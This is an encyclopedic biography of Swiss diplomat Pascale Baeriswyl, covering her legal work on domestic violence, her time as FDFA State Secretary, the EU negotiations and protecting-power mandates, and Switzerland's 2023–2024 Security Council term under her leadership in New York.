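# Pascale Baeriswyl: Swiss State Secretary and ambassador to the United Nations

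## Legal training and diplomatic posts before 2016

Pascale Baeriswyl (born 1968) is a Swiss lawyer who has worked since 2000 for the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), Switzerland's foreign ministry. She was the first woman to serve as State Secretary, from 2016 to 2019, and then became ambassador to the United Nations in New York, where she represented Switzerland during its first Security Council term. According to her most recent official biography, the FDFA's *Curriculum Vitae Pascale Baeriswyl*, she takes over the Swiss mission to the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, the 46-state organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, on 1 September 2026. The biography also lists a teaching post in global governance at the University of Basel from the same month.

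A member of the Federal Council, the seven-person Swiss government, heads the FDFA. The State Secretary ranks second and is the ministry's most senior diplomat, but is an appointed official with no seat in the government. Under the Swiss *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997), state secretaries support the minister and take on some of the minister's work, particularly in dealings with foreign authorities. A Permanent Representative is the ambassador who heads a country's mission to an international organisation and speaks there on the government's behalf. The ambassador's speeches therefore set out the government's position, which may differ from the ambassador's private views.

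The UN Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind all UN member states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they can vote but not veto. Baeriswyl entered the Swiss diplomatic service in 2000, two years before Switzerland joined the UN following a popular vote.

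### Law, domestic violence and the Basel civil court

Baeriswyl grew up in Basel and studied there, in Geneva and in Paris. In 1994 she earned a *Lizentiat* (the old Swiss equivalent of a master's degree) in private and public law at the University of Basel, with an emphasis on European law. She earned a second in 1998, in history, French literature and linguistics, specializing in neurolinguistics, the study of how the brain handles language.

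According to the FDFA, in 1994, between her two degrees, she became a researcher and legal adviser on domestic violence for the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, and she also taught at the university's chair of criminal law. The best documented part of her work on domestic violence is a Basel project called Halt-Gewalt ("stop violence"). The city's women's shelter, its equality office and a men's forum launched the project in 1997 under a national research programme on everyday violence and organised crime, according to *Häusliche Gewalt* (2013), by the canton of Basel-Stadt's justice and security department.

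The project began after shelters and victims' advisers complained that the authorities did little to protect women from violent partners and very seldom took action against the men. Halt-Gewalt brought together the state and private bodies that dealt with such cases, had them check whether their practice protected victims, and tried out new procedures with them. Peter Aebersold, who was responsible for the project, summarised the results in *Halt-Gewalt. Ein öffentlich-privates Interventionsmodell gegen Gewalt im sozialen Nahraum*. A legal study found that cantonal police law and criminal procedure gave the authorities noticeably more room to intervene than they had assumed. A study of case files from before the project found that one in five criminal complaints for offences such as assault, threats, coercion, rape and homicide concerned domestic violence, and that the authorities had dropped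 three quarters of the proceedings.

After two years the researchers recorded a marked fall in investigations that the authorities closed without a formal decision. Aebersold added that firm measures against offenders would need institutions to adapt over a longer period, and later figures support this. The Justiz- und Sicherheitsdepartement des Kantons Basel-Stadt reported that prosecutors dropped 80 per cent of their domestic violence proceedings in 2011, 46 per cent of those at the victim's request. Prosecutors were using a narrow definition of domestic violence at the time, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 1990s figure of three quarters, but it gives no sign of a lasting change.

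The project's publications suggest a division of labour. Andrea Büchler wrote a dissertation on the police, criminal and civil law of intervention, while Daniela Gloor and Hanna Meier published the empirical work on the police. Baeriswyl and these three wrote the final report of 2000, which covered the foundations and evaluation of the pilot project. Baeriswyl also ran the practical side for a time. The World Economic Forum's *Pascale Baeriswyl* names Halt-Gewalt as the office against domestic violence that she headed, and the FDFA dates this to 1999 and 2000. The FDFA calls it the cantonal office, but Halt-Gewalt became part of the canton's justice department only in July 2003. When Baeriswyl headed it, it was still a pilot project, with money from the Science Foundation until May 2000.

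In 1998 she also won election to the civil court of the canton of Basel-Stadt, where she served for three years as an ordinary judge. The post was part-time, which explains how she could hold it alongside the research and the management of Halt-Gewalt. The FDFA's English-language *Curriculum Vitae Pascale Baeriswyl* of 2023 omits that the post was part-time, but the newer German version includes it. Sched's 2016 conference biography, *Pascale E. Baeriswyl*, dates her service from 1998 to 2000, which agrees with the official version if one counts calendar years.

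### Hanoi, Bern, Brussels and New York

Baeriswyl entered the diplomatic service as a trainee, according to the Swiss government's *Pascale Baeriswyl appointed FDFA state secretary* (2016). She trained at the Directorate of International Law, the FDFA's legal service in Bern, from 2000 to 2001 and at the embassy in Hanoi from 2001 to 2002. From 2002 to 2005 she was deputy head of the ministry's human rights section, with responsibility for Asia and the Pacific. The section belonged to the Human Security Division, which handles the FDFA's peace and human rights policy.

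Baeriswyl moved to Brussels in 2005, where she worked on foreign and security policy at the Swiss mission to the European Union. Switzerland is not an EU member and manages the relationship through many bilateral agreements, so the mission does much of the work of an embassy.

From 2008 to 2013, Baeriswyl headed the political team at the Swiss mission to the UN in New York. Swissinfo's *Swiss ambassador to UN appointed to Council of Europe* describes her as a Security Council observer in those years. Countries without a seat can watch the Council's public meetings, but they have to learn about the closed ones from diplomats who attended. She later represented Switzerland on the Council when it was an elected member.

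In 2013 she returned to the Directorate of International Law. According to the World Economic Forum's biography, she first headed the Asset Recovery Task Force and later took over the sections for international law and for treaties. By 2016 she was the directorate's vice-director, with the title of ambassador, and led a division that contained the task force and both sections. Sched lists Swiss neutrality, the UN Charter and the legal side of Switzerland's negotiations with the EU among her main topics.

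The division also dealt with Switzerland's work as a depositary, the state that keeps the original of a treaty and records which countries have joined it. Switzerland does this for some 80 multilateral treaties, according to the FDFA's *General, Treaties and Asset Recovery*, which describes the division's present-day successor. The best known are the Geneva Conventions, the core of international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought and protects people who are not fighting.

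### The task force on asset recovery

Asset recovery means finding, freezing, confiscating and returning money that foreign rulers and officials have stolen and placed abroad. The Swiss term for the people concerned is "politically exposed persons", which the FDFA's *Asset Recovery in cases of foreign politically exposed persons (PEPs)* (2026) defines as holders of prominent public functions in a foreign country, such as heads of state, ministers, senior judges, generals, leading party officials and managers of important state companies. Swiss policy also covers their close associates, because a president's money is often held in someone else's name.

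Switzerland's first landmark case dates from 1986, when the Federal Council froze the accounts of Ferdinand Marcos, the deposed dictator of the Philippines. For decades afterwards the government had no specific law for such freezes and relied on article 184, paragraph 3, of the constitution, which lets the Federal Council issue emergency ordinances to safeguard the country's interests. The Council used this power again in February 2014, days after Viktor Yanukovych lost power in Ukraine. When the government later argued for a statute, it said the practice was unsatisfactory under the rule of law and had too little democratic legitimacy.

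Switzerland already had an act on the restitution of illicit assets, but its conditions were so narrow that the country could not use it for Egypt or Tunisia, as the campaign group Public Eye (2015) pointed out in a briefing on the new bill. Public Eye saw two real innovations in the bill, which extended confiscation to cases where cooperation with the country of origin had proved impossible and gave Swiss authorities a legal basis for sending unsolicited information to foreign prosecutors, so that the prosecutors could draft a usable request for help.

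Baeriswyl held the post during this change of system. In May 2013 the Federal Council instructed the FDFA to draw up a strategy on the money of deposed rulers with the other federal authorities concerned, and the Council adopted the strategy in 2014. Parliament passed the Foreign Illicit Assets Act on 18 December 2015, and it took effect on 1 July 2016, five months before Baeriswyl left the directorate. For nearly all of her time there, the freezes were therefore based on the constitution.

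Under the act, when a ruler has fallen or is about to, the Federal Council can issue an ordinance listing people whose assets in Switzerland must be blocked by banks. The Federal Council's *Ordonnance de blocage de valeurs patrimoniales dans le contexte de la Tunisie* (2016), one of the first under the new act, also allows the FDFA to have other authorities mark real estate in the land register or seize luxury goods. The owners keep their property rights during the freeze, which can last at most ten years.

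The other country's prosecutors must then open criminal proceedings and ask Switzerland for mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one state's judiciary gathers evidence or secures property for another's. The FDFA's *Freezing of assets* stresses that they must also show that the money is of criminal origin. If they succeed, the money can be returned. If the foreign courts have tried to confiscate it and cannot, the Federal Council may take the case to Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, whose ruling can be appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. The Swiss government's *Over CHF 130 million from entourage of former Ukrainian President Yanukovych targeted* describes this second route as reserved for exceptional circumstances.

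The FDFA may negotiate an agreement on how the returned money will be spent and who will monitor it. The purpose is to keep the funds from flowing back into corruption, and past returns have financed programmes in health, education and good governance, according to the FDFA's *Return of illicit assets of foreign politically exposed persons (PEPs)* (2026). By the end of 2016 Switzerland had returned some USD 2 billion over thirty years, according to the Swiss government's *The Directorate of International Law briefs the public* (2016). In February 2026 the FDFA put the total at "over USD 2 billion", so most of the money was returned before the new act could have made a difference.

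The three large freezes that were running between 2013 and 2016 had very different outcomes, and the reasons lay mostly outside Switzerland.

| Country | Start of freeze | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 2011 | Small returns in 2016 and 2017; freeze expired in January 2021 at the ten-year limit |
| Egypt | 2011 | Egyptian courts dropped the main cases; Federal Council lifted the freeze in December 2017 |
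| Ukraine | 2014 | Federal Council opened Swiss confiscation proceedings in February 2023 over more than CHF 130 million |

The Egyptian case shows how much the system depends on foreign courts. Switzerland had blocked about CHF 700 million belonging to Hosni Mubarak's circle. In March 2014, an Egyptian court sentenced 529 members of the Muslim Brotherhood to death. Valentin Zellweger, the head of the Directorate of International Law, said on Swiss television that the authorities now had to proceed more carefully because Swiss law requires respect for human rights. Swissinfo's *Death sentences delay return of Egyptian assets* concluded that an early return was unlikely. Acquittals and settlements in Egypt then removed the basis for the Swiss proceedings.

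To help Ukraine's investigation, Switzerland paid for a financial investigator to work in Kyiv from December 2014 with the Prosecutor General's team and specialists from the International Centre for Asset Recovery in Basel, according to the Swiss government (2015). Even so, nine years passed between the freeze and the confiscation proceedings. The sums returned to Tunisia were modest. In May 2016 the Swiss ambassador in Tunis handed over a cheque worth about USD 234,000, which the UN crime research institute UNICRI (2016) welcomed as a very positive step. A year later Swiss prosecutors released a further EUR 3.5 million with the consent of its holder, a relative of the former president.

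Baeriswyl's personal role in these cases is hard to establish. Official accounts credit the Federal Council, the prosecutors and the ambassadors in the countries involved, and her superior, Zellweger, spoke about the cases in public. The government's September 2016 release places the task force in Baeriswyl's division, and is better evidence than a Zawya report (2016) that calls Zellweger its director. This indicates that she was the senior official responsible for the subject, but does not show that she decided any particular freeze or return.

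The same caution applies to the diplomacy around the cases. In 2014 Switzerland brought 90 experts from 30 countries to a seminar in Lausanne, where they condensed the lessons of seven earlier meetings into ten guidelines for recovering stolen assets, according to the Basel Institute on Governance, the centre's parent body. Asset recovery was the task force's field, but the guidelines were a group effort.

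The Swiss Federal Audit Office later examined the whole system and criticized the act's limited reach, the lack of clear criteria for attaching conditions to the return of frozen money, and the poor public information about what happens to that money.

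## State Secretary from 2016 to 2019

The Federal Council appointed Baeriswyl State Secretary on 30 September 2016, when Didier Burkhalter was foreign minister. She succeeded Yves Rossier, who had held the post for more than four years and became ambassador to Russia. The competition was open, and the Swiss government said she came first at every stage and had the skills to strengthen how it implemented its foreign policy strategy for 2016 to 2019. She took office on 1 December 2016 and also became head of the Directorate of Political Affairs. Her deputy in both roles was another woman, Krystyna Marty Lang, who had until then headed the Swiss mission in Kosovo.

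Baeriswyl was the first woman to serve as State Secretary, although Micheline Calmy-Rey had led the ministry as foreign minister from 2003 to 2011, according to swissinfo.ch, the international news service of the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation. Baeriswyl belongs to the Social Democratic Party in Basel, while Burkhalter was a Liberal. The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ) put her party in its headline, "Sozialdemokratin wird Chefdiplomatin" ("Social Democrat becomes chief diplomat"), and the *Tages-Anzeiger* called her Burkhalter's surprising choice. Both parties sit in the Federal Council, so she did not come from the opposition.

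### The negotiations with the European Union

The bilateral treaties give Switzerland access to much of the EU's single market, but EU law keeps changing and most of the treaties have no mechanism for incorporating the changes. The EU held that every participant in the single market must apply and interpret its rules consistently, including new ones. From 2014 the two sides therefore negotiated an institutional agreement, a framework for the main market-access treaties. It was meant to set out how Switzerland would adopt new EU rules, how both sides would interpret and supervise them, and who would settle disputes.

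The FDFA's *Some of the notes might change, but the music remains* explains that the Swiss government wanted the agreement because it would secure long-term market access. Opponents feared that EU judges would gain influence over Swiss law, and trade unions feared it would weaken the rules that protect Swiss wages from cheaper competitors.

Rossier had led the institutional talks until 2015, when Jacques de Watteville took over. In February 2017 the government decided that Baeriswyl would succeed de Watteville on 1 April. She was to coordinate the discussions together with the negotiators for each subject, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *State Secretary Pascale Baeriswyl to coordinate negotiations with EU starting 1 April* (2017).

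She kept the task for ten months. Burkhalter announced his resignation in June 2017, and in September parliament elected Ignazio Cassis to the Federal Council. swissinfo.ch's *New foreign affairs minister ready for EU challenge* named relations with the EU as one of his main challenges at the ministry. Those relations worsened in December, when the EU granted the Swiss stock exchange only limited access to its market and Switzerland began to reconsider a promised payment of CHF 1.3 billion.

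At the end of January 2018 the Federal Council made Roberto Balzaretti, then head of the Directorate of International Law, director of European affairs, with responsibility for all negotiations with the EU and the title of state secretary. Baeriswyl kept her title and remained responsible for relations with the rest of the world. Cassis wanted one person in charge of the European file. He called the change an "organisational reset" that brought "clarity about who does what and when", swissinfo.ch reported. The government gave itself ten months to break the deadlock. Cassis did not publicly criticize Baeriswyl's work, but the decision meant she no longer handled the most important negotiation in Swiss foreign policy.

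Balzaretti finished negotiating the text in 2018. The Federal Council sent it out for consultation without accepting or rejecting it. In October 2020 the government replaced Balzaretti too, appointing Livia Leu. Ammann (2024) collected the press comment in *Vorstellung der neuen Chefunterhändlerin für die Verhandlungen mit der EU*, a chronicle from the University of Bern. *Le Temps* counted Balzaretti as the fourth diplomat to have "stumbled" over the agreement, after Rossier, Baeriswyl and de Watteville. Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's delegation for Switzerland, remarked that football would not allow so many substitutions. The NZZ thought the turnover pointed to the Federal Council as the real problem, because it had let Burkhalter carry on for too long without asking critical questions.

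The NZZ's explanation fits the record better than the idea that any one negotiator failed. Baeriswyl had only ten months, under two ministers. Balzaretti had more time and a clear mandate and delivered a text, but still could not get the government to back it. The government also reversed the 2018 division of labour. From January 2021 it merged the directorates for political and European affairs into a single State Secretariat under Leu, making the State Secretary responsible for both areas again.

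In May 2021 Switzerland broke off the talks after seven years, citing "substantial differences", according to swissinfo.ch's *Swiss and EU ministers have ‘good and friendly’ chat*. The two sides later began negotiating a broader package of agreements. In November 2024 Cassis and Maroš Šefčovič, a vice-president of the European Commission, hoped to conclude these negotiations by the end of that year, according to the FDFA's *Ignazio Cassis holds meeting with Maroš Šefčovič* (2024). By July 2025 the ministry was talking to Germany about the opening of the Swiss consultation on the finished package (FDFA, 2025). The package needs the approval of parliament and probably of the voters. Until it is approved, the existing bilateral treaties continue to govern the relationship.

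### Good offices and protecting-power mandates

After January 2018, Baeriswyl's best documented work was in good offices, the help a third country gives to states or parties in conflict by hosting talks, mediating or carrying messages. The most formal kind is acting as a protecting power, which means looking after one country's interests in another after the two have broken off diplomatic relations.

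A mandate of this kind begins when two countries break off relations and close their embassies. Each still has citizens in the other who lose passports, marry or end up in prison. Switzerland offers to step in or is asked to, and all parties must agree, including the country where it will act. They then settle which tasks Switzerland will take on. These vary a great deal, as the FDFA's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980* shows. In Tehran, a Swiss section handles all consular business for the United States, including passport applications, changes in civil status and help for American citizens. Russia and Georgia, by contrast, use their own staff in each other's capitals, under formal Swiss protection.

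Switzerland gets only its expenses back. Philippe Welti, a former Swiss ambassador to Iran, said in swissinfo.ch's *Need a diplomatic messenger?* that the Swiss do the work anyway because they want to be helpful and because the mandates keep a small country in the minds of other governments.

Iran and Saudi Arabia broke off relations in January 2016, and both accepted a Swiss offer to act as protecting power. Burkhalter opened negotiations on the terms in February, ten months before Baeriswyl became State Secretary. swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland confirms protecting power mandate* described the agreement as the main outcome of Burkhalter's trip to Riyadh, the first by a Swiss foreign minister in 60 years of relations. Settling the details took until 25 October 2017, when the Federal Council approved the mandates and the Swiss embassies in Riyadh and Tehran signed the agreements, according to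 the Swiss Federal Council's *Good offices* (2017).

Both mandates covered consular services. According to the German international broadcaster DW, the Swiss embassy in Riyadh was to give travel advice and assistance to Iranians in Saudi Arabia, and the Swiss embassy in Tehran was to do the same for Saudis. The two governments also regularly negotiated pilgrimages to Mecca through the Swiss, according to swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland loses two mandates as protecting power*.

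The mandate between Iran and Canada was narrower. Canada had broken off relations with Iran in 2012 and closed its embassy in Tehran. Switzerland agreed to represent Iranian interests in Canada, but without consular services, according to swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland to represent Iranian interests in Canada*. It would therefore act only as a go-between for the two governments. Iran and Switzerland signed the agreement in Bern on 13 June 2019, during their annual consultations, which also covered regional tensions and human rights. Baeriswyl met her Iranian counterpart there that day.

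When the ministry announced her departure, swissinfo.ch's *Foreign ministry number two to take up new role* credited her with driving the creation of four new mandates. The fourth was for the United States in Venezuela.

| Mandate | Swiss agreement | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran in Saudi Arabia | October 2017 | Consular services | Ended in 2023 |
| Saudi Arabia in Iran | October 2017 | Consular services | Ended in 2023 |
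| Iran in Canada | June 2019 | Contact between governments, no consular services | Still on the FDFA's list |
| United States in Venezuela | April 2019 | None in practice | Venezuela never gave its consent |

This gives Baeriswyl too much credit, since Burkhalter began the first two mandates and the last never took effect. In her official biography, the FDFA writes more modestly that she placed particular emphasis on good offices, and gives the mandates as examples. It also counts more than 70 bilateral consultations and negotiations that she led as State Secretary, and mentions Swiss contributions to the peace processes in Colombia, Nepal and Mozambique. She was responsible for this work as the ministry's senior diplomat, and the Iranian–Canadian mandate most clearly dates from her tenure.

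In the summer of 2019, when tensions in the Gulf were high, she also offered Swiss help in person. After the meeting with the Iranians, she travelled to Muscat on 1 and 2 July and to Jeddah on 21 July, and a Kuwaiti visit to Switzerland was scheduled for 25 July. According to the FDFA (2019), the purpose was to assure these governments that Switzerland was willing to help defuse the situation. The FDFA did not mention any talks that resulted from the offer.

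In *Business and human rights can go together, says foreign policy boss*, a swissinfo.ch interview from late 2019, Baeriswyl attributed the growing demand for Swiss mandates to a worsening world, with many "hotspots" where countries were downgrading their relations. Countries that use Switzerland as a messenger do not always choose it as a mediator. In March 2023 China brokered a deal between Iran and Saudi Arabia to restore relations, and the Swiss mandates ended. Thomas Minder, an independent member of the Swiss upper house, called it a missed opportunity for Switzerland, which already had the trust of both sides. The Social Democrat Fabian Molina thought that China had more influence.

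### Saudi Arabia, Pilatus and human rights

The same interview contains the fullest public account of her views as State Secretary. She said that Switzerland talks to all countries, which she considered one of its greatest strengths, and that it discusses human rights and international law with them as much as economic relations. She called the frequency of clashes between business and human rights "overrated", since good economic relations cannot last with a country in a dire state at home. When a real conflict of interest arises, she said, the political level must decide and take responsibility.

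The interviewer tested this with the example of Saudi Arabia. Ueli Maurer, who held the rotating Swiss presidency in 2019, had called off a visit there after the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, in which top Saudi officials were suspects. He then went in October 2019 and met Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The interviewer asked whether Switzerland had just waited for public attention to fade.

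"No," Baeriswyl replied. She said the challenge was how to deal with countries that violate human rights or have no democratically elected government. She added that she had been in Saudi Arabia that summer and had had "a very long discussion about human rights and the Khashoggi case". This is a good defence of talking to Riyadh, but it does not explain the timing of Maurer's trip. The ministry's report on her visit lists the death penalty, freedom of expression and women's rights among the subjects she raised, but not the Khashoggi case.

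There is also some evidence that the policy of talking to everyone limited Switzerland's criticism of other governments. Switzerland had called for a fair judicial process over Khashoggi but was less critical than some other countries, according to Expatica, a news site for foreigners living abroad. Valentin Zellweger, Baeriswyl's former superior and by then a Swiss ambassador to the UN, said that Switzerland was "in a special position" because of its mandate for Saudi Arabia and Iran. The mandate gave Switzerland access to both governments, but also a reason to be careful with them.

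On 26 June 2019, a month before her Saudi trip, her Directorate of Political Affairs ordered Pilatus, an aircraft manufacturer in central Switzerland, to stop working for the militaries of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were both fighting in Yemen. Pilatus maintained their PC-21 training aircraft and managed the spare parts. The directorate classed this as logistical support for armed forces and found it incompatible with Swiss foreign policy objectives, according to the FDFA (2019). It gave the company 90 days to withdraw, but allowed similar work in Qatar and Jordan. Pilatus called the ban "a slap in the face" for its more than 2,000 employees and went to court, as swissinfo.ch's *Pilatus challenges ‘export ban’ to Saudi Arabia and UAE* reported.

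The weekly *Weltwoche* then claimed that Baeriswyl had influenced the decision. Its source was an anonymous letter it had not authenticated. The FDFA (2019) rejected the claim and said that the responsible division had decided the case on legal grounds, after briefing Cassis.

The Federal Administrative Court later annulled the ban. It held that the ministry should have considered wider interests of state, such as the country's security and industrial base, and that normally only the Federal Council could weigh these and grant an exception. The ministry had made a political assessment "which was not its responsibility", according to swissinfo.ch's *Pilatus can continue to work in Saudi Arabia and the UAE*. The ruling contradicted the ministry's description of the ban as purely legal. It was also close to the rule Baeriswyl had given in the interview, that politicians should decide when business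 and other foreign policy goals conflict. Her directorate had decided such a conflict in the Pilatus case without the Federal Council.

Her other large task in 2019 was to lead the writing of the foreign policy strategy for 2020 to 2023. For the first time, the strategy started from a report by a group of experts from inside and outside government. Baeriswyl was a member of the group, along with academics, think-tank staff and representatives of the insurer Swiss Re and the engineering company ABB. Asked about the attention to business, she said it had always been the embassies' job to open doors for Swiss companies and universities, and that the report had perhaps made this more visible. The strategy was also meant to involve the other ministries more closely, so that Switzerland would act more coherently abroad.

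### Departure for New York

On 21 August 2019 the government announced that Baeriswyl would remain State Secretary until the end of the year and take over the mission to the UN in New York in spring 2020, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *FDFA State Secretary Pascale Baeriswyl to head Switzerland's mission to the UN* (2019). Cassis told the press that the New York post rotates at fixed intervals, that she had applied when it became free, and that she was the best candidate. Baeriswyl called it a "now or never" opportunity. This explanation is plausible, since she had already led the mission's political team and Switzerland was campaigning for its first seat on the Security Council. The Basel Social Democrats had also courted her in June for a seat in the cantonal government, but she declined.

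Her departure can also be read less favourably, because Cassis had already reduced her post by removing the EU negotiations from it. In its report on the announcement, swissinfo.ch recalled that decision and captioned a photograph of her and Cassis "Separated", but reported no quarrel between them. A personal rift is conjecture, although the reduction of her job is well documented. Cassis did not name a successor that day. He said the future of the post would depend on the new foreign policy strategy, which Baeriswyl was still writing.

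## Ambassador in New York and Switzerland's first Security Council term

Baeriswyl took over the Swiss mission to the UN in New York in June 2020, nine years into Switzerland's candidacy for the Security Council. The Federal Council had studied the idea from 2007 to 2010, won the support of parliament's foreign affairs committees and put the country forward in January 2011, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA)'s final report on the term, *Schlussbericht über das Mandat der Schweiz im UNO-Sicherheitsrat (2023-2024)* (2025). On 9 June 2022 the General Assembly elected Switzerland with 187 of 190 votes. The result shows broad goodwill, though Switzerland and Malta were the only candidates for the two seats open to their regional group. Baeriswyl led the mission through the last two years of the campaign and the whole term, from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024.

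### Neutrality and the Council seat

The harder argument was at home, where members of parliament asked whether a seat would damage Switzerland's good offices and protecting-power mandates, and how freely the country could act between the great powers. A Security Council member has to vote on wars, sanctions and military interventions, and any of these votes can offend a government that might later need a neutral messenger. In a 2015 report to parliament, the Federal Council replied that Switzerland could stay neutral on the Security Council and would gain another platform for mediation.

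Baeriswyl defended that conclusion before the election in an article for Swissinfo, *When it comes to violations of international law, Switzerland is not neutral*. She argued that the Council acts as an arbitrator, not a party to conflicts, and that its task of preventing war matches the aims of Swiss neutrality. She added that other neutral states, such as Austria, Ireland and Costa Rica, also serve on it. She described neutrality as a narrowly defined political tool that does not excuse Switzerland from taking positions on difficult questions.

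Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the question more pressing, because Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia. In April 2023 a Swiss representative criticized Russia's transfer of Ukrainian children at an informal Council meeting that Russia had convened. PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, suggested to Baeriswyl in an interview that the statement was "very un-neutral" (*Swiss Neutrality Is Not a Barrier to Condemning Violations of International Law*, 2023). She answered that the legal core of neutrality lies in the Hague Conventions, which require equal treatment of the warring parties, and that Switzerland had never been indifferent to breaches of international law. She said it had followed EU sanctions in cases of flagrant violations for nearly thirty years.

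Her legal argument is sound. The FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026) lists military duties: a neutral state stays out of wars between other states, gives the parties no military support, keeps its territory closed to them and treats them equally when it regulates private arms exports. Voting in the Council breaches none of these duties, and the law of neutrality does not apply to military operations that the Council authorises.

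The political objection is harder to answer, because a mediator also needs the warring governments to regard it as neutral. In 2024 Baeriswyl said that neutrality was "no longer an issue" in the Council and that others respected it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss neutrality no longer an issue at the UN Security Council*. The article also mentions Russia's frequent accusations that Switzerland had abandoned its neutrality. In at least one case, Switzerland gained mandates instead of losing them as feared. EDA credits the country's profile on the Council with helping to bring new protecting-power mandates for Ecuador, which was also an elected member.

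Swiss voters settled part of the dispute on 27 September 2026, when 70.15 per cent rejected an initiative to write stricter neutrality into the constitution. It would have limited military cooperation and banned sanctions against warring states unless the UN had adopted them. Because of that exception, the vote was more about the EU's sanctions against Russia than about the Council seat.

### Voting, drafting and presiding

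A Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so the five permanent members cannot pass one alone. Before the term began, Baeriswyl cited this rule as the reason elected members matter. In Swissinfo's *Ambassador*, she said their role was to remind the permanent members of their responsibilities and to offer moderate positions.

Elected members can also gain influence as penholders, who draft the Council's texts on a given subject, decide which objections to accept and choose when to call a vote. Switzerland shared this role with Brazil on humanitarian aid to Syria in 2023 and held it alone in 2024. With Ghana and later Sierra Leone, it drafted the texts on the UN office for West Africa and the Sahel, whose mandate the Council extended by three years. In 2023 it also drafted the text renewing the EU's peace force in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which some 20 Swiss soldiers serve.

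Baeriswyl chaired the committee that oversees the sanctions against North Korea. The committee relied on a panel of experts for most of its information until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and then had to look for other sources.

Her votes followed instructions from Bern. In November 2021 the Federal Council had decided to use the existing procedures for other UN bodies, in which the ministries agree on a position and the FDFA sends it to New York. The Federal Council itself would decide if ministries disagreed, if the matter had major political consequences, or if the Security Council was to create new sanctions or authorise a military intervention. An ambassador under such instructions can still shape a text through tactics, timing and contacts, but the official record seldom shows this.

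Switzerland held the Council presidency in May 2023 and October 2024. The president sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and can add debates on subjects it chooses. In Swissinfo's *‘The expectation is for Switzerland to show its reliability’*, Baeriswyl described the role as more ceremonial and administrative than political. If a member requests a meeting on Ukraine, for example, the president schedules it, whether or not it is likely to bring peace closer.

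Federal Councillors chaired eight meetings in those two months, including most of the prominent ones. Cassis opened the first presidency with a debate on trust and peace, in which more than 70 states took part. At a later meeting, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency presented five principles for protecting the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. Viola Amherd, the defence minister, chaired a debate that started the negotiations on UN funding for the African Union's peace missions, and the Council adopted a resolution on this in December 2023. During the second presidency, the Council held its first informal retreat with its African Union counterpart. It also held a meeting on science that produced a presidential statement, which all fifteen members must agree on.

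### The veto on cross-border aid to Syria

Shortly before the first presidency, Baeriswyl counted aid deliveries to north-western Syria among Switzerland's early successes, according to Swissinfo's *‘Switzerland is a trustworthy player’ in diplomacy, says Swiss UN ambassador*. In January 2023 the Council had renewed the mechanism that let the UN bring aid across the Turkish border without the Syrian government's consent. The renewal lasted six months, and the mechanism ended in July.

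The Council had created the cross-border aid mechanism for Syria in 2014 because members did not trust the government to distribute aid fairly in opposition-held areas. Of the four original crossings, only Bab al-Hawa remained in the mandate. Russia and China regarded the mechanism as a temporary exception that undermined Syria's sovereignty, and wanted more aid to go through government-held territory.

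*In Hindsight* (2023), published by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the negotiation. On 29 June Switzerland and Brazil proposed a twelve-month renewal. Russia wanted six months, while the United States and the United Kingdom wanted to add two crossings that Syria had opened after the February earthquake. The penholders added language on deliveries across the front lines and on mine clearance, then put the text under a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. Russia objected on 7 July and circulated its own draft.

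The three African members and the United Arab Emirates then suggested nine months, and all ten elected members backed this on 10 July, the day the mandate expired. The Emirates also passed on a proposal from Russia and Syria for six months, with three more if the Syrian government consented in writing. Switzerland and Brazil left it out because they believed most members would refuse it.

On 11 July their nine-month draft received 13 votes. Russia vetoed it and China abstained (UN Security Council, 2023). Russia's own draft received two votes in favour and three against, and all ten elected members abstained.

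Brazil's ambassador presented the joint draft before the vote, and Baeriswyl spoke after it. She said that nine months would have carried the aid through the winter and promised that the veto would not end "our tireless efforts to find a solution", according to UN Press' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. The Russian ambassador called the vote a show and claimed that the text was meant to provoke a veto. His claim is hard to reconcile with the concessions the penholders had made on the length of the mandate and on deliveries through government territory. The two sides still disagreed about three months of the mandate's length and about whether aid should depend on the Syrian government's consent, and neither changed its position on consent.

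Two days later Syria allowed the UN to use Bab al-Hawa for six months, but demanded that the UN avoid contact with groups it called terrorist and let the Red Cross and the Syrian Red Crescent supervise distribution. The UN's humanitarian office objected that neither organisation was present in the area. The UN had also lost its mandate to monitor shipments at the crossing, and donors feared that aid would go missing. In earlier years Russia had vetoed a draft and then negotiated another, but this time it declined when the penholders tried to continue negotiating.

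### Resolution 2730 on humanitarian and UN personnel

The Swiss had more success with a text of their own on the safety of aid workers. Brazil had started work on the subject in late 2023, with support from China, and Switzerland negotiated the resolution for about two months in spring 2024. Baeriswyl introduced it on 24 May. According to the meeting's verbatim record, *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (UN Security Council, 2024), she told the Council that more than 250 humanitarian workers had died in 2023 and that national and locally recruited staff made up over 90 per cent of those affected. The Council adopted the text by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining.

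The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2730 (2024)* updates a resolution from 2014. It demands that warring parties respect their existing obligations towards humanitarian and UN personnel, explicitly including local staff, and condemns disinformation and incitement against them. It urges states to investigate attacks within their jurisdiction and prosecute those responsible for serious violations. Its most practical provisions direct the Secretary-General to propose protective measures within six months, brief the Council every year and alert it quickly when widespread problems arise.

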